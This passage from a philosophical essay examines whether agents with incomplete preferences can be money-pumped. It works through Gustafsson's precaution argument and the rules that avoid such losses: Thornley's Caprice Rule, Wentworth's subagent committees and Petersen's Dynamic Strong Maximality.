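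An agent can also satisfy beta by declining to choose. If they will only choose an option that is at least as preferable as all the others, they will choose nothing from {B, A−}, and beta places no constraint on them. Van Hees and colleagues call such a menu a hard choice, and mention an interpretation on which the decision maker refuses or defers. That works for someone who can put off the decision, but a person offered two contracts with a deadline will end up with one of them or neither.

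### Which half of dynamic consistency fails?

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* divides dynamic consistency into two requirements. Plans that the agent finds acceptable now should stay acceptable as time passes, and any continuation that the agent finds acceptable later should have been acceptable at the start.

Maximality meets the requirement that acceptable plans stay acceptable. If the person prefers nothing available on Monday to B, they prefer nothing available on Friday to B, because everything available on Friday was already available on Monday. This follows from another of Sen's conditions, property alpha, which says that an option chosen from a menu must still be chosen when other options are removed. Maximality satisfies alpha whether or not preferences are complete.

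But maximality violates the requirement that later continuations were acceptable earlier, because it permits A− on Friday after ruling it out on Monday. Beta would have prevented this. Suppose the person sets out on Monday for B, an acceptable plan. By alpha, B is still acceptable on Friday. If A− were acceptable on Friday too, then by beta either both A− and B were acceptable on Monday or neither was. But only B was, so under beta A− could not be acceptable on Friday.

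Economists usually study a different kind of inconsistency, in which the agent's tastes change. *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) gives the decision maker one preference ranking for today and another for tomorrow. The decision maker uses today's ranking to choose the first step, knowing that tomorrow's ranking will determine what follows. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020), the inconsistent agent prefers one act to another today but will prefer the other tomorrow whether or not some event happens.

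Suppose the person prefers music to law on Monday but law to music by Friday. They turn down A for the sake of the orchestra, and on Friday they strictly prefer A− to B. The plan they liked on Monday is now unacceptable and the one they rejected is the only acceptable plan, so both requirements fail. To stick to the orchestra, they would have to act against their Friday preferences, which is why Ulysses had himself tied to the mast in advance. A person with a gap can join the orchestra on Friday without acting against any preference, but they can't use Friday's preferences to predict what they will do. Someone who foresaw the change of taste could predict that they would end up with A−, and so would accept A on Monday.

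The philosophy paper *Rational choice* bases its definition of rationality on something close to the requirement that fails here. Choices are rational, on this definition, if every result a person might reach step by step is one they might have chosen directly from all the results available at the start. Someone who follows maximality through the recruiter's offers fails this test, because they might reach A, B or A− but would choose only A or B directly. According to the paper, the test does not require beta. A person can violate beta and still pass, as long as they always avoid menus from which they might choose something they would have rejected at the start. Keeping A does this in the single-souring case.

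### The holiday puzzle

Sometimes no first step avoids the danger. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley discusses such a case, the holiday puzzle, which he credits to the philosopher Brian Hedden. A person has no ranking between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari, even if either one comes with an extra $50 of spending money. On Monday they must put $50 into one of two boxes, one holding safari tickets and the other diving tickets. On Tuesday they take one box. They know all this on Monday.

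Suppose they put the money in the safari box. On Tuesday they can have the safari with $50 or the diving without it. They have no preference between these, so maximality permits either. If they take the diving, they end up with $50 less than if they had put the money in the diving box on Monday and made the same choice. But if they had put it in the diving box, they could have made the same mistake by taking the safari. They may later regret Monday's choice, as Gustafsson says of the first trade, but they can't learn to be more careful on Monday, since both boxes carry the same risk.

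Bradley explains the change between Monday and Tuesday by imagining "avatars" of the person, each of whom has filled in the missing preferences in a different way. There are four avatars if we leave ties aside and assume that the money doesn't affect how the two holidays compare.

| Avatar's ranking, best first | Choice on Tuesday if the $50 is in the safari box |
|---|---|
| diving + $50, safari + $50, diving, safari | safari + $50 |
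| diving + $50, diving, safari + $50, safari | diving |
| safari + $50, diving + $50, safari, diving | safari + $50 |
| safari + $50, safari, diving + $50, diving | safari + $50 |

On Monday all four avatars agree that the person should not end up with the diving and no money, because they all prefer the diving with $50. Putting the money in the safari box removes that better option. One avatar then favours the diving without the money, which was already its second choice, but that avatar would have put the money in the diving box. Each of the person's two steps is therefore best according to some complete ranking, though no single ranking makes both best.

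Bradley uses the puzzle to show that three attractive claims conflict: that preferences can be incomplete, that maximality is enough to make a choice permissible, and that it's impermissible to take the box without the money on Tuesday. Martin Peterson and Adam Elga deny that preferences can be incomplete, Hedden seems to accept that a rational person may leave the $50 behind, and Bradley denies that maximality is enough. Hedden's position is hard to accept if the person cares only about the holiday and the money, since they knew on Monday how to get the same holiday and an extra $50.

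### Trading only for something better

One simple way for the person to avoid ending up with A− is to keep what they have unless offered something they strictly prefer. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes this policy in *Why Subagents?*, using the example of an agent that keeps whichever pizza it already has, pepperoni or mushroom. He models the agent as a committee of "subagents", each with its own utility function, in which any member can veto a trade that would make it worse off. The committee would accept a free swap between two options that every member ranks equally, but it never swaps options with a preferential gap between them, because at least one member would be worse off.

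The two utility functions of the person choosing between law and music can be the members of such a committee. The law-leaning member gives A a utility of 10 and B a utility of 5, so it vetoes the recruiter's first trade and the person keeps A. If the person had started with B, the music-leaning member would have vetoed the swap for A− because it would have cut that member's utility from 10 to 4. In both cases, the person avoids the worse-paid legal contract.

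In the single-sweetening case, the law-leaning member vetoes the first trade for the same reason. But both members would gain if the person ended up with A+ instead of A, one going from 10 to 11 and the other from 5 to 6. The person can get A+ only by trading for B first, so the veto prevents both gains.

| How the person chooses | Possible results if the second offer is A− | Possible results if the second offer is A+ |
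|---|---|---|
| Judges each trade alone, by maximality | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Reviews all remaining results at each step, by maximality | A, B or A− | B or A+ |
| Trades only for something strictly preferred | A | A |

The losses are A− in the middle column and A in the right column. Wentworth wrote that the committee can't be exploited and doesn't throw away resources. The first claim holds in these trades, but the second is doubtful, because the person passed up $1,000 they could have had by making two trades they had no objection to.

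Wentworth himself later described this problem, with David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*. In their example, a committee of two holds a mushroom pizza. One member vetoes a swap for anchovy and the other vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they never get pepperoni, although both prefer it to mushroom. The policy also depends on having something to keep. In the holiday puzzle, the person owns neither box on Tuesday, so a rule about when to trade doesn't determine which one to take.

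### Losing without being forced to

Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. His example is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes, and who prefers less sugar when they can't taste a difference. They therefore prefer one lump to two, and two to three. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefer three. The drinker has a cup with one lump, and a seller makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the drinker accepts one. The seller first offers to go away for a small payment, then to swap the cup for one with two lumps, and then to swap it for one with three.

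The drinker reasons backwards. They would accept the last offer, because they prefer three lumps to one. Turning down the swap for two lumps would therefore leave them with three, and they prefer two, so they would accept that swap. Turning down the first offer would then leave them with two lumps, and they prefer one lump even after the small payment. So they accept the first offer and pay to keep the cup they already had.

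The single-souring pump is non-forcing, meaning that maximality permits both trades but requires neither. This makes it an unreliable way to take somebody's money, because the recruiter must first trade the orchestra's contract for A, and the person may then refuse the second trade. Suppose the orchestra's contract is worth $2,000 more to the recruiter than A, and the person makes the second trade half the time. The recruiter gains $1,000 in half the cases and loses $2,000 in the other half. Gustafsson therefore finds non-forcing pumps implausible as exploitation schemes. His objection is weaker if the two contracts are worth the same to the recruiter, who would then either gain $1,000 or break even.

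Whether anyone profits makes no difference to the person who ends up with A−. They have $1,000 less than if they had refused every offer, and they knew from the start that they could refuse. Gustafsson counts this as a violation of rationality even though the pump is non-forcing, because they have paid for something they could have kept for free. He is more lenient about ending up with less than another sequence of choices would have brought, since he thinks this can happen to agents with rational preferences when the series of trades is infinite. By that standard, missing A+ is a lesser fault than ending up with A−. But both recruiters' sequences have only two trades, and in each the person forgoes $1,000 that they want and could have had. Suppose someone judges each trade alone and tosses a fair coin whenever maximality leaves them free to choose. They would end up with A− in a quarter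 of single-souring cases and miss A+ by refusing the first trade in half of single-sweetening cases.

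## Can such an agent be forced into a loss?

The single-souring pump is non-forcing, meaning that the agent's preferences allow it to lose but don't compel it to. If every pump against preferential gaps were non-forcing, an agent with gaps would be unexploitable in Petersen's sense. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues that a forcing pump exists. He first argues that a rational person would refuse the recruiter's first trade, then designs a series of offers in which the same caution costs the person money.

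### The case for caution

In the single-souring case, the recruiter offers to swap A (the law firm's contract) for B (the orchestra's), and then B for A−. Gustafsson argues from four premises that making the first swap is irrational, even for someone who then keeps B. This is surprising, because a person who keeps B has lost nothing by their own standards.

He calls one of them the Irrationality of Single Sourings. If someone who knows the whole decision tree passes up X and later takes a soured version of X, their sequence of choices is irrational. This applies even if refusing every offer would have left them with something other than X, so it covers more than paying for something they could have kept for free.

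Swapping A for B and then B for A− is therefore irrational, but this does not settle which trade was the mistake. Gustafsson's Principle of Rational Decomposition holds that if a person's beliefs and preferences are in order but they make an irrational sequence of choices, then some choice in the sequence was irrational. So at least one of the two trades must have been. His reason is that nobody makes a whole sequence of choices at once. If no step was irrational, the person did not violate a requirement of rationality at any moment, and it is hard to see how a ban on the sequence could have guided them away from completing it.

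By Decision-Tree Separability, the mistake was not the swap of B for A−. By then A is out of reach and the person has no preference between B and A−, so neither choice is irrational. (Gustafsson stops short of calling either choice "permitted", but this scruple makes no difference to the argument.)

The remaining premise, the Principle of Future-Choice Independence, is that what a person will in fact choose later does not affect whether their current choice is rational, or whether their beliefs and preferences are rational when they make it. What they expect to choose later may affect this, so the principle is compatible with backward induction.

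The proof supposes that the person swaps A for B without violating any requirement of rationality, and derives a contradiction.

1. Imagine that the person goes on to swap B for A−. Their earlier beliefs and preferences would be the same as if they had kept B, because a later choice doesn't change the past. So those beliefs and preferences are still in order.
2. By the Irrationality of Single Sourings, the two trades together are irrational.
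3. By Rational Decomposition, at least one of the trades is irrational.
4. By Separability, swapping B for A− is not irrational, so swapping A for B is.
5. By Future-Choice Independence, swapping A for B is irrational even if the person then keeps B.

Gustafsson calls the general result Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose someone can either take X now or move on to a choice between X− and Y. They prefer X to X−, they don't prefer Y to X−, and they know all this in advance. Then rationality requires them to take X.

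He also proposes a broader rule, precautionary backward induction, though he considers his argument for it slightly less conclusive. The rule compares the results that a person could reach from each option without making an irrational choice later. Choosing X over Y is irrational if the person prefers some such result of Y to some such result of X, and prefers no such result of X to any such result of Y. This prohibits swapping A for B, because the swap has a possible downside and no upside.

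A cautious person therefore avoids the single-souring pump, but caution doesn't help in the Dual-Souring Money Pump, which Gustafsson traces to Peter Hammond. The recruiter now makes a second offer whatever the person does. If they swap A for B, the recruiter offers A− for B. If they keep A, the recruiter offers B− for A, where B− is the orchestra's contract with $1,000 less. Someone who swaps might end up with A− when they could have had A, and someone who doesn't might end up with B− when they could have had B. Both first choices carry the same kind of risk, as in the holiday puzzle, so precautionary backward induction rules out neither.

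A cautious agent can therefore still lose, but this pump is non-forcing too.

### Paying $1,000 to end the conversation

In the Precaution Money Pump, the person starts with A. The recruiter makes up to four offers and stops as soon as the person accepts one. If the person refuses all four, they keep A.

| Offer | If they accept | If they refuse | What Gustafsson's rules imply |
|---|---|---|---|
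| 1 | A−, the legal contract with $1,000 less | Offer 2 | Accept |
| 2 | A−−, the legal contract with $2,000 less | Offer 3 | Either |
| 3 | B, the orchestra's contract | Offer 4 | Accept |
| 4 | B−, the orchestra's contract with $1,000 less | Keep A | Either |

The person has no preference between B and any of the three legal contracts, or between A and B−. They know the whole list in advance and reason from the bottom of the table upwards.

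If they ever reached offer 4, they would choose between A and B−. They have no preference between them, so they might choose either.

At offer 3 they can take B or move on to that choice. B− is a souring of B, and they don't prefer A to B−, so by Minimal Unidimensional Precaution they take B.

So at offer 2 they are in effect choosing between A−− and B. They have no preference between these either, and might choose either.

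At offer 1 they can take A− or move on, which in effect gives them a choice between A−− and B. A−− is a souring of A−, and they don't prefer B to A−−, so by the same principle they take A−.

The person therefore accepts a $1,000 pay cut at the first opportunity, although they could have kept their full salary by saying no four times. They never pick an option at random in this reasoning, and the recruiter never has to part with the orchestra's contract, so the pump is forcing.

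The person's caution affects two of their choices. At offer 3, it would lead them to take B before getting the chance to keep A, so they don't expect to end up with A. They therefore see the pay cut at offer 1 as a sensible way to avoid the bigger one at offer 2.

The recruiter can raise the price if small differences in money never lead the person to prefer one of two options they could not rank before. Gustafsson adds earlier stages to the scheme, so that the person first chooses between paying the recruiter a large sum to go away and facing a long series of similar offers with gradually smaller payments.

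For comparison, suppose the person were indifferent between A and B. They would then prefer A to B− and refuse offer 4. At offer 3 they could take B or hold out for A. They prefer both A and B to either pay cut, so they would refuse offers 1 and 2 and end up with A or B without a loss.

This check matters because a pump that also worked on people with complete preferences would not support completeness. Gustafsson's later paper, *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*, also argues that incomplete preferences leave an agent open to money pumps. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) describe agents with complete preferences as immune to the set-ups in that paper and in the book. They add, about their own pump for people who dislike ambiguous evidence, that anyone who treats vulnerability as a mark of irrationality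 also needs to prove that suitable preferences are safe.

The pump also depends on the earlier assumption that if two options remain unranked when one is made slightly worse, they also remain unranked when the other is made slightly worse instead. Suppose the person can't rank a worse-paid legal career against music, but does prefer A to B−. They would then keep A at offer 4, so at offer 3 they would no longer risk ending up with B−. A would again be a possible result, and caution would now count against both pay cuts. Gustafsson considers a possible exception. Someone might be unable to rank existing against never having existed, and it is unclear what a slightly worse version of never existing would be. He sets this aside because nobody faces a choice whose result is that they never existed.

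### What someone would do after a mistake

Solving a pump from the end assumes that the person would choose rationally at offers 2, 3 and 4. But if rationality requires them to accept offer 1, they can reach those later offers only by irrationally refusing it. Someone who has just made a mistake might make another, or might at least doubt that they will choose well from then on. If the person at offer 1 predicted later mistakes, the solution could be different.

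Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, regard the usual assumption as implausible for this reason. For agents with circular preferences, they avoid it by using decision problems that end as soon as the agent makes a choice that backward induction prescribes. The coffee seller's offers form such a problem, because backward induction prescribes accepting each offer, and accepting ends the conversation.

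Gustafsson needs a longer argument for the Precaution Money Pump, because at offer 2 the person may refuse and go on to offer 3. He assumes only that the person stays rational at every point they can reach without an irrational choice, and that at each of those points they trust themselves to be rational at any other such point. He then shows that they can't reach offer 2 without an irrational choice.

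1. Suppose they could reach offers 2, 3 and 4 without an irrational choice. Then they would be rational at offer 4 and might choose either A or B−. Knowing this at offer 3, they ought to take B, so refusing it would be irrational. But they can reach offer 4 only by refusing offer 3, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose instead that they could reach offers 2 and 3 without an irrational choice. Since they can't also reach offer 4 in this way, refusing offer 3 must be irrational, and they would take B there. At offer 2 they might then choose either A−− or B. Knowing this at offer 1, they ought to take A−, so they couldn't have reached offer 2 rationally after all.
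3. Suppose, finally, that they could reach offer 2 without an irrational choice. By the previous step, refusing offer 2 must be irrational, so they would take A−−. At offer 1 they would then be choosing between A− and A−−. They prefer A−, so refusing it would be irrational, which is another contradiction.

Refusing offer 1 is therefore irrational, and Gustafsson reaches this conclusion without assuming anything about how people behave after mistakes. His argument thus avoids an objection that the economist Ken Binmore had made to backward induction in general, though it has weak points elsewhere.

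### Why not refuse and choose well later?

An obvious response is that the person should refuse all four offers and keep A, or refuse two and take B. Neither course goes against any of their preferences, and nobody can make them take A−− or B−. On this view, they have no reason to pay $1,000 to avoid a choice they could make well.

Treating the later choice as a gamble sharpens the worry. If the person would toss a fair coin at offer 4, refusing offer 3 amounts to an even gamble between A and B−. On the utility function that leans toward law, A scores 10 and B− scores 4, so the gamble averages 7, against 5 for B. On the function that leans toward music, A scores 5 and B− scores 9, so the gamble again averages 7, against 10 for B. The two functions rank B and the gamble in opposite orders, so the person has no preference between taking B and refusing it, yet precaution requires them to take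 it.

Offer 1 gives a similar result. Even if Gustafsson is right that refusing it leads to either A−− or B, with the same utilities the person prefers A− to that gamble only if the chance that they would take A−− is at least six in seven. Someone who chooses by tossing a coin has only a one-in-two chance of taking A−−, so they do not prefer A− to the gamble.

If the person were indifferent between A and B, any chance of B− would make the gamble worse than B, and caution at offer 3 would be sensible. Some of the appeal of precaution may come from thinking of gaps as ties. Elsewhere in *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson uses a related rule called dominance backward induction. It prohibits X only if every result that might follow from Y is at least as preferable as every result that might follow from X, and at least one result of Y is preferred to one of X. He notes that the two rules are equivalent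 when preferences are complete. When preferences have gaps, the rules can prohibit different choices. The person doesn't find A− at least as preferable as B, so the dominance rule doesn't require them to accept offer 1 or any of the other offers, and someone who adopted it would never be forced into a loss.

Gustafsson derived Minimal Unidimensional Precaution from four premises rather than from a view about gambles, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of the premises.

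Future-Choice Independence is one candidate. It conflicts with Gustafsson's 2016 view that swapping A for B is irrational if the person goes on to take A−, and permissible if they keep B. Ralf Bader suggested much the same in 2019, and most of us would judge the trades this way in hindsight. Gustafsson gave up the view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on events that haven't happened yet, which makes it hard to use as advice unless the person can already tell what they will do.

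Rabinowicz attacked Rational Decomposition in 2012 with a device like Bradley's avatars. Suppose a person is undecided between two complete rankings, one that puts B above A and A above A−, and another that puts A above A− and A− above B. Swapping A for B is an improvement on the first ranking, and swapping B for A− is an improvement on the second. Both rankings put A above A−, so the pair of trades is irrational although neither trade is. Gustafsson objected that this works only if the person judges each trade in isolation. Rabinowicz then suggested supposing that the person is wrongly confident that they will keep B. Gustafsson replied that even then, a ban on the sequence doesn't guide the person away from completing it at any particular moment.

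A person who remembers giving up A could follow the ban by refusing A− when the recruiter offers it. Gustafsson anticipates this and points out that taking A− would then be irrational, so Rational Decomposition would still hold. But Separability would be violated, because the choice would be irrational only because of something the person can no longer get. His defence of Rational Decomposition therefore persuades only those who already accept Separability.

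### Someone who knows their own habits

The case for simply choosing well is strongest when the person knows how they will choose. Suppose they always settle deadlocks in favour of law and are certain of this. At offer 4 they would keep A. At offer 3 they would in effect be choosing between B and A, and would again favour law. Both pay cuts are worse than A, so they would refuse those too and keep their full salary.

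A person who always settles deadlocks in favour of music does equally well. They would take B− at offer 4, so they would take B at offer 3, since they prefer it to B−. They would refuse the pay cut at offer 2 to get B, and do the same at offer 1. They end up in the orchestra at full pay. Neither person loses anything, and each could have predicted this at the start. Under Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, both should have paid the recruiter $1,000.

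Teddy Seidenfeld and Rabinowicz discussed tie-breaking rules of this kind in 2000. Gustafsson replies that his argument for precaution assumes nothing about what the person expects to do, so its premises should be just as plausible when the person is certain they will follow such a rule. He thinks the puzzlement comes from a related objection, that it may seem irrational for someone with this certainty not to follow the rule when the time comes. If it is irrational, the proof fails, because taking A− could then be the irrational step. But this conflicts with Separability, since nothing still available makes A− a worse choice than B.

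The reply is logically correct, but it doesn't make the conclusion easier to accept. In backward induction, the person relies on predictions about their later choices. Gustafsson relies on one himself when he treats offer 2 as a choice between A−− and B, and that prediction counts because he thinks it would be irrational to refuse B at offer 3. A prediction based on habit may be just as certain, but the person has to ignore it because departing from the habit wouldn't be irrational. This distinction is odd for someone who wants to know what will happen if they refuse.

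The Irrationality of Single Sourings also looks less secure here. Suppose someone swaps A for B with excellent grounds for certainty that they will keep B, and then, to their own surprise, trades B for A−. They knew the decision tree, so the premise implies that their two trades were irrational. But they didn't foresee the loss, and the argument from capability concerned only losses that an agent can foresee. One could reasonably blame the loss on a false prediction rather than on either trade. Gustafsson could answer that they knew a loss was possible and had the power to avoid it, but that is a stricter standard than the one we started with.

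An agent with gaps in their preferences and a dependable habit is therefore hard to money-pump, unless we already accept separability, the principle that only the remaining options and the agent's preferences between them can make a choice irrational. Separability also prevents the agent from using their memory of what they turned down. A critic complains in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* that Gustafsson seems to assume agents with no memory. Strictly, he allows them to remember the offers they refused, but not to treat those offers as relevant to what is rational now. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality is a local rather than a global requirement on actions.

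| Premise | Who rejects it | Ground for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Tree Separability | Defenders of resolute choice; Thornley, in his policy for agents with gaps | Earlier plans or refused options can bear on a present choice |
| Irrationality of Single Sourings | Hedden, to judge by the holiday puzzle | A rational person may leave the $50 behind |
| Rational Decomposition | Rabinowicz | A sequence can be irrational although no choice in it is |
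| Future-Choice Independence | Gustafsson in 2016; Bader | The first trade is irrational only if the person later takes A− |
| Backward induction at points reachable without irrational choices | Defenders of resolute choice | The person can carry out a plan instead of predicting their later choices |
| Gaps survive a slight worsening on either side | No critic named here; Gustafsson discusses a possible exception | Never existing may have no slightly worse version |
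| A merely possible pump is enough to condemn the preferences | Bales, when the question is what AI systems will be like | A flaw that nobody exploits may cost less than removing it |

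## Which choice rules avoid the loss?

In Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, a person who treats the options they have turned down as irrelevant to their later choices loses $1,000. Thornley's Caprice Rule, a policy for agents with preferential gaps, makes those options relevant. An agent that follows it may choose either of two options when it has a preferential gap between them, but may not choose anything it disprefers to an option it has already turned down.

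### Looking back and looking ahead

In the single-souring case, the person has not turned anything down when the recruiter offers to swap A for B, so they may keep A or swap it. If they swap, they have turned down A, so the Caprice Rule forbids them to take A−, even though they have no preference between A− and B. They therefore end up with A or B.

Remembering past choices isn't enough to avoid the loss in the single-sweetening case, where the recruiter's second offer is A+. When the person decides whether to swap A for B, they haven't yet been offered A+ and have refused nothing, so a rule based only on past choices lets them keep A. If they do, the recruiter leaves and they miss out on $1,000.

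In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley adds the missing half of the rule, which is that the agent should not settle for an option when it can see a way to something it prefers. The agent with the mushroom pizza therefore makes at least the first trade if it can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni. Likewise, the person with the contracts swaps A for B. They may then keep B or take A+, since they do not prefer anything they have turned down to either one.

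Foresight also affects what counts as turning something down. In the holiday puzzle, the person only chooses on Monday which box to put the $50 in, and nobody offers them a diving holiday with the money. If they choose the safari box, the Caprice Rule forbids them to take the diving holiday without the money on Tuesday only if giving up the chance of diving with $50 counts as turning it down. So they have to remember every option they could have reached, not just those they were offered. On this reading, they go on safari with $50 or diving with $50, depending on the box they chose.

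The rule also avoids the loss in the Precaution Money Pump. The person can see at offer 1 that they will keep A if they refuse every offer, so accepting either pay cut would mean settling for less. At offer 3 they may take B or hold out for A. If they hold out, they have turned down B, so the rule bars them from taking B− at offer 4. This removes the risk that justified Gustafsson's caution at offer 3. He would object that the rule violates separability, but that objection concerns whether the rule is rational and doesn't change the outcome of following it.

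The Caprice Rule can leave a person with nothing to choose if it is treated as a flat prohibition. Suppose they turn down A for the orchestra, the orchestra goes bankrupt, and the only offers left are A− and A−−. They prefer A to both, so the rule forbids both, even though they should obviously take A−. The rule works better as a way of choosing among the options that a person's preferences already permit, as in Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality. That version is based on a rule for single choices that differs slightly from maximality.

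### Options that stand or fall together

That rule comes from Richard Bradley (not the Seamus Bradley who discussed the holiday puzzle), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). He argues that if we allow gaps in preferences, we should also stop insisting on transitivity, because it can force a comparison on someone who has no basis for one. His example is a teacher who knows only roughly how good three pupils are.

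| Pupil | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher puts one pupil above another in a subject only if the first pupil's whole range is higher. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths and their ranges in English overlap, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Carol is clearly better than Bob at maths but clearly worse at English, so the teacher ranks them equal. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol. Richard Bradley thinks the teacher may rank them that way but doesn't have to.

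The teacher's ranking may not be intransitive. Bob and Carol have opposite strengths, much like the two careers. If a slightly better mark for Bob would not put him ahead of Carol, then the teacher has a preferential gap between them rather than being indifferent, and the ranking is transitive. The later results don't depend on this example, because they also cover agents with transitive preferences.

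Richard Bradley replaces transitivity with Suzumura consistency, the condition that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. The teacher meets this condition because, although a chain of weak preferences leads from Ann through Bob to Carol, the teacher does not rank Carol above Ann. The economist Kotaro Suzumura proved that preferences meet the condition if and only if filling in the gaps can produce a complete and transitive ranking. For the teacher, that ranking would have to put Ann first and the other two joint second.

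Now suppose the teacher has one prize to give. Maximality rules out Bob, since the teacher ranks Ann above him, but permits giving the prize to Carol, since the teacher ranks nobody above her. Richard Bradley objects that this treats Bob and Carol differently even though the teacher ranks them equal. His own rule, Strong Maximality, permits an option if and only if no available option is strictly preferred to it or to anything connected to it by a chain of ties among the available options. To apply it, the teacher crosses out everyone who ranks below somebody else, then keeps crossing out anyone who ties with a crossed-out pupil until there is nobody left to cross out. This removes Bob, who ranks below Ann, and then Carol, who ties with Bob, so Ann gets the prize.

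If Ann and Carol were the only candidates, the teacher could choose either, and the same is true of Bob and Carol. But the teacher can't choose Carol when all three are candidates, so we can't work out what Strong Maximality permits from choices between pairs alone.

Strong Maximality can also rule out every option. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y but is indifferent between Y and Z and between Z and X. The rule eliminates Y because the agent prefers X, then Z because the agent is indifferent between it and Y, and then X because the agent is indifferent between it and Z. These preferences are not Suzumura consistent, since a chain of indifferences leads from Y back to X, which the agent prefers to Y. For a finite set of options, Richard Bradley proves that Strong Maximality always leaves something to choose if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent.

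The new rule changes nothing for the person choosing between law and music, because their preferences are transitive. With transitive preferences, anything preferred to Bob would also be preferred to whoever ties with Bob, so maximality would already have ruled out both. Once the person has given up A, Strong Maximality permits both A− and B, just as maximality does. Suzumura consistent preferences are safe only from forcing money pumps, although Richard Bradley writes that they are not vulnerable to money pumps.

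### Adding a memory

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* applies Strong Maximality to whole plans and adds a condition about the past. At each node, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) permits a plan if and only if it satisfies two clauses:

(a) Strong Maximality permits the plan among all the plans still available at that node.

(b) If any plan that satisfies (a) was strongly maximal at the start of the tree, this one was too.

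Clause (b) as stated above still compares plans with A after the person has given A up. Petersen's summary is looser. Under that version, the agent picks, from the plans that are acceptable now, one that no other such plan strictly dominated earlier. This could be read as comparing a plan only with plans that are still available. When the recruiter offers A−, those plans are keeping B and taking A−. The person never preferred B to A−, so on this reading DSM would permit A−, the loss it is supposed to prevent. But Petersen also proves that an agent using DSM never reaches a result that was not strongly maximal at the start, and this requires the comparison to include A.

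At the second node of the single-souring pump, B and A− both satisfy clause (a). At the start, when A was still available, Strong Maximality permitted A and B but not A−, so clause (b) rules out A− and the person keeps B.

In the single-sweetening case, A+ rules out A at the start, so the person must swap A for B. After the swap, B and A+ both satisfy clause (a), and both were strongly maximal at the start, so the person may choose either.

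If the orchestra goes bankrupt and leaves the person with A− and A−−, clause (a) permits only A−. Neither option was strongly maximal when A was available, so clause (b) removes nothing and the person takes A−. Petersen describes clause (b) as a partial tie-breaker, which never requires the agent to choose against its preferences.

| How the person chooses | Second offer is A− | Second offer is A+ | Precaution Money Pump |
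|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality or Strong Maximality, reviewing all remaining results at each step | A, B or A− | B or A+ | A, B or B− |
| Caprice Rule with memory only | A or B | A, B or A+ | A or B |
| Caprice Rule with memory and foresight | A or B | B or A+ | A or B |
| DSM | A or B | B or A+ | A or B |

For an agent with foresight, the Caprice Rule gives the same results as DSM in all three cases. The two can differ when preferences are not transitive. If the teacher first decides whether to drop Bob and then picks a winner, the Caprice Rule lets the prize go to Carol, because the teacher never turned down anyone they rank above her. DSM rules this out because Carol was not strongly maximal while Bob was in the running.

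### Choosing without foresight, and planning afresh

Petersen proves six propositions about how such agents fare. They cover myopic, naive and sophisticated choosers separately, because decision theorists disagree about which an agent should be.

Proposition 1 covers myopic agents, which judge each offer as if it were the last. No forcing pump works on such an agent if it has Suzumura consistent preferences, applies Strong Maximality and knows what each option leads to. A forcing pump has to compel every trade, and Strong Maximality compels a trade only when the agent strictly prefers the offer to what it holds. A forcing pump that started with A and ended with A− would therefore need a chain of preferences leading from A− back to A. Since the agent also prefers A to A−, this would be a cycle containing a strict preference, which Suzumura consistency excludes.

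Proposition 1 is compatible with Gustafsson's forcing pump for a person with transitive preferences and gaps. The person in that pump accepts the pay cut at offer 1 because they foresee the later offers and follow a principle of caution about them. A myopic person would compare the pay cut only with the contract they already hold, prefer the contract and refuse. Proposition 1 shows that preferences with gaps don't compel a loss on their own, but it doesn't settle whether rationality also requires the caution.

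A myopic agent can still lose by making trades it could have refused, so the remaining propositions concern agents that look ahead. According to Proposition 2, under certainty, a naive chooser that uses DSM meets both of Petersen's requirements for dynamic consistency, including the one that maximality fails.

1. The agent starts on a plan that Strong Maximality permits when all the plans are available.
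2. At the next node, fewer plans remain. Removing plans can't produce a new rival to this one or a new chain of ties, so Strong Maximality still permits it.
3. At least one plan that satisfies clause (a) was therefore strongly maximal at the start, and clause (b) removes all the plans that were not.
4. The same is true at every later node.

The agent can therefore reach every result that was strongly maximal at the start, and no others. This makes it opportunistic in Petersen's sense, since it never carries out a plan that another available plan strictly dominates. Petersen rightly calls the proposition unsurprising, since clause (b) more or less requires it. The proposition is still useful because it shows that an agent can meet this requirement without ever acting against its preferences. The agent can even forget its original plan, as long as it remembers which plans were available.

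Proposition 3 extends this to trees with chance events, where a plan must specify what the person will do in each contingency. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the person gets any job offers. On each of their two utility functions, a plan's expected value is the average of its value if they get offers and its value if they don't. If two plans differ only in that one leads to A after a successful toss and the other leads to A−, the first is better by half a point on both functions. A plan with a dominated continuation is therefore dominated. So every plan the person finds acceptable at the start has acceptable continuations wherever it might lead, and clause (b) again rules out continuations that were not acceptable at the start.

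The proof requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Suppose the law firm is good at predicting what candidates will do, and interviews only those it expects to accept the standard salary. On Monday, the person's best plan is to accept the standard salary, because planning to haggle would probably cost them the interview. But once they are in the interview, they can get A+ by haggling, so a naive chooser abandons the plan and haggles. The person has no preferential gap between A and A+, and a naive chooser with complete preferences would do the same, so Petersen blames this failure on naive choice, not incompleteness.

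### Working backwards from an open question

In 1995 Rabinowicz proposed a splitting procedure for sophisticated choosers whose preferences leave a later choice open. The agent divides the problem into cases, one for each choice it might make at the open node, solves each case by ordinary backward induction, and then compares the solutions.

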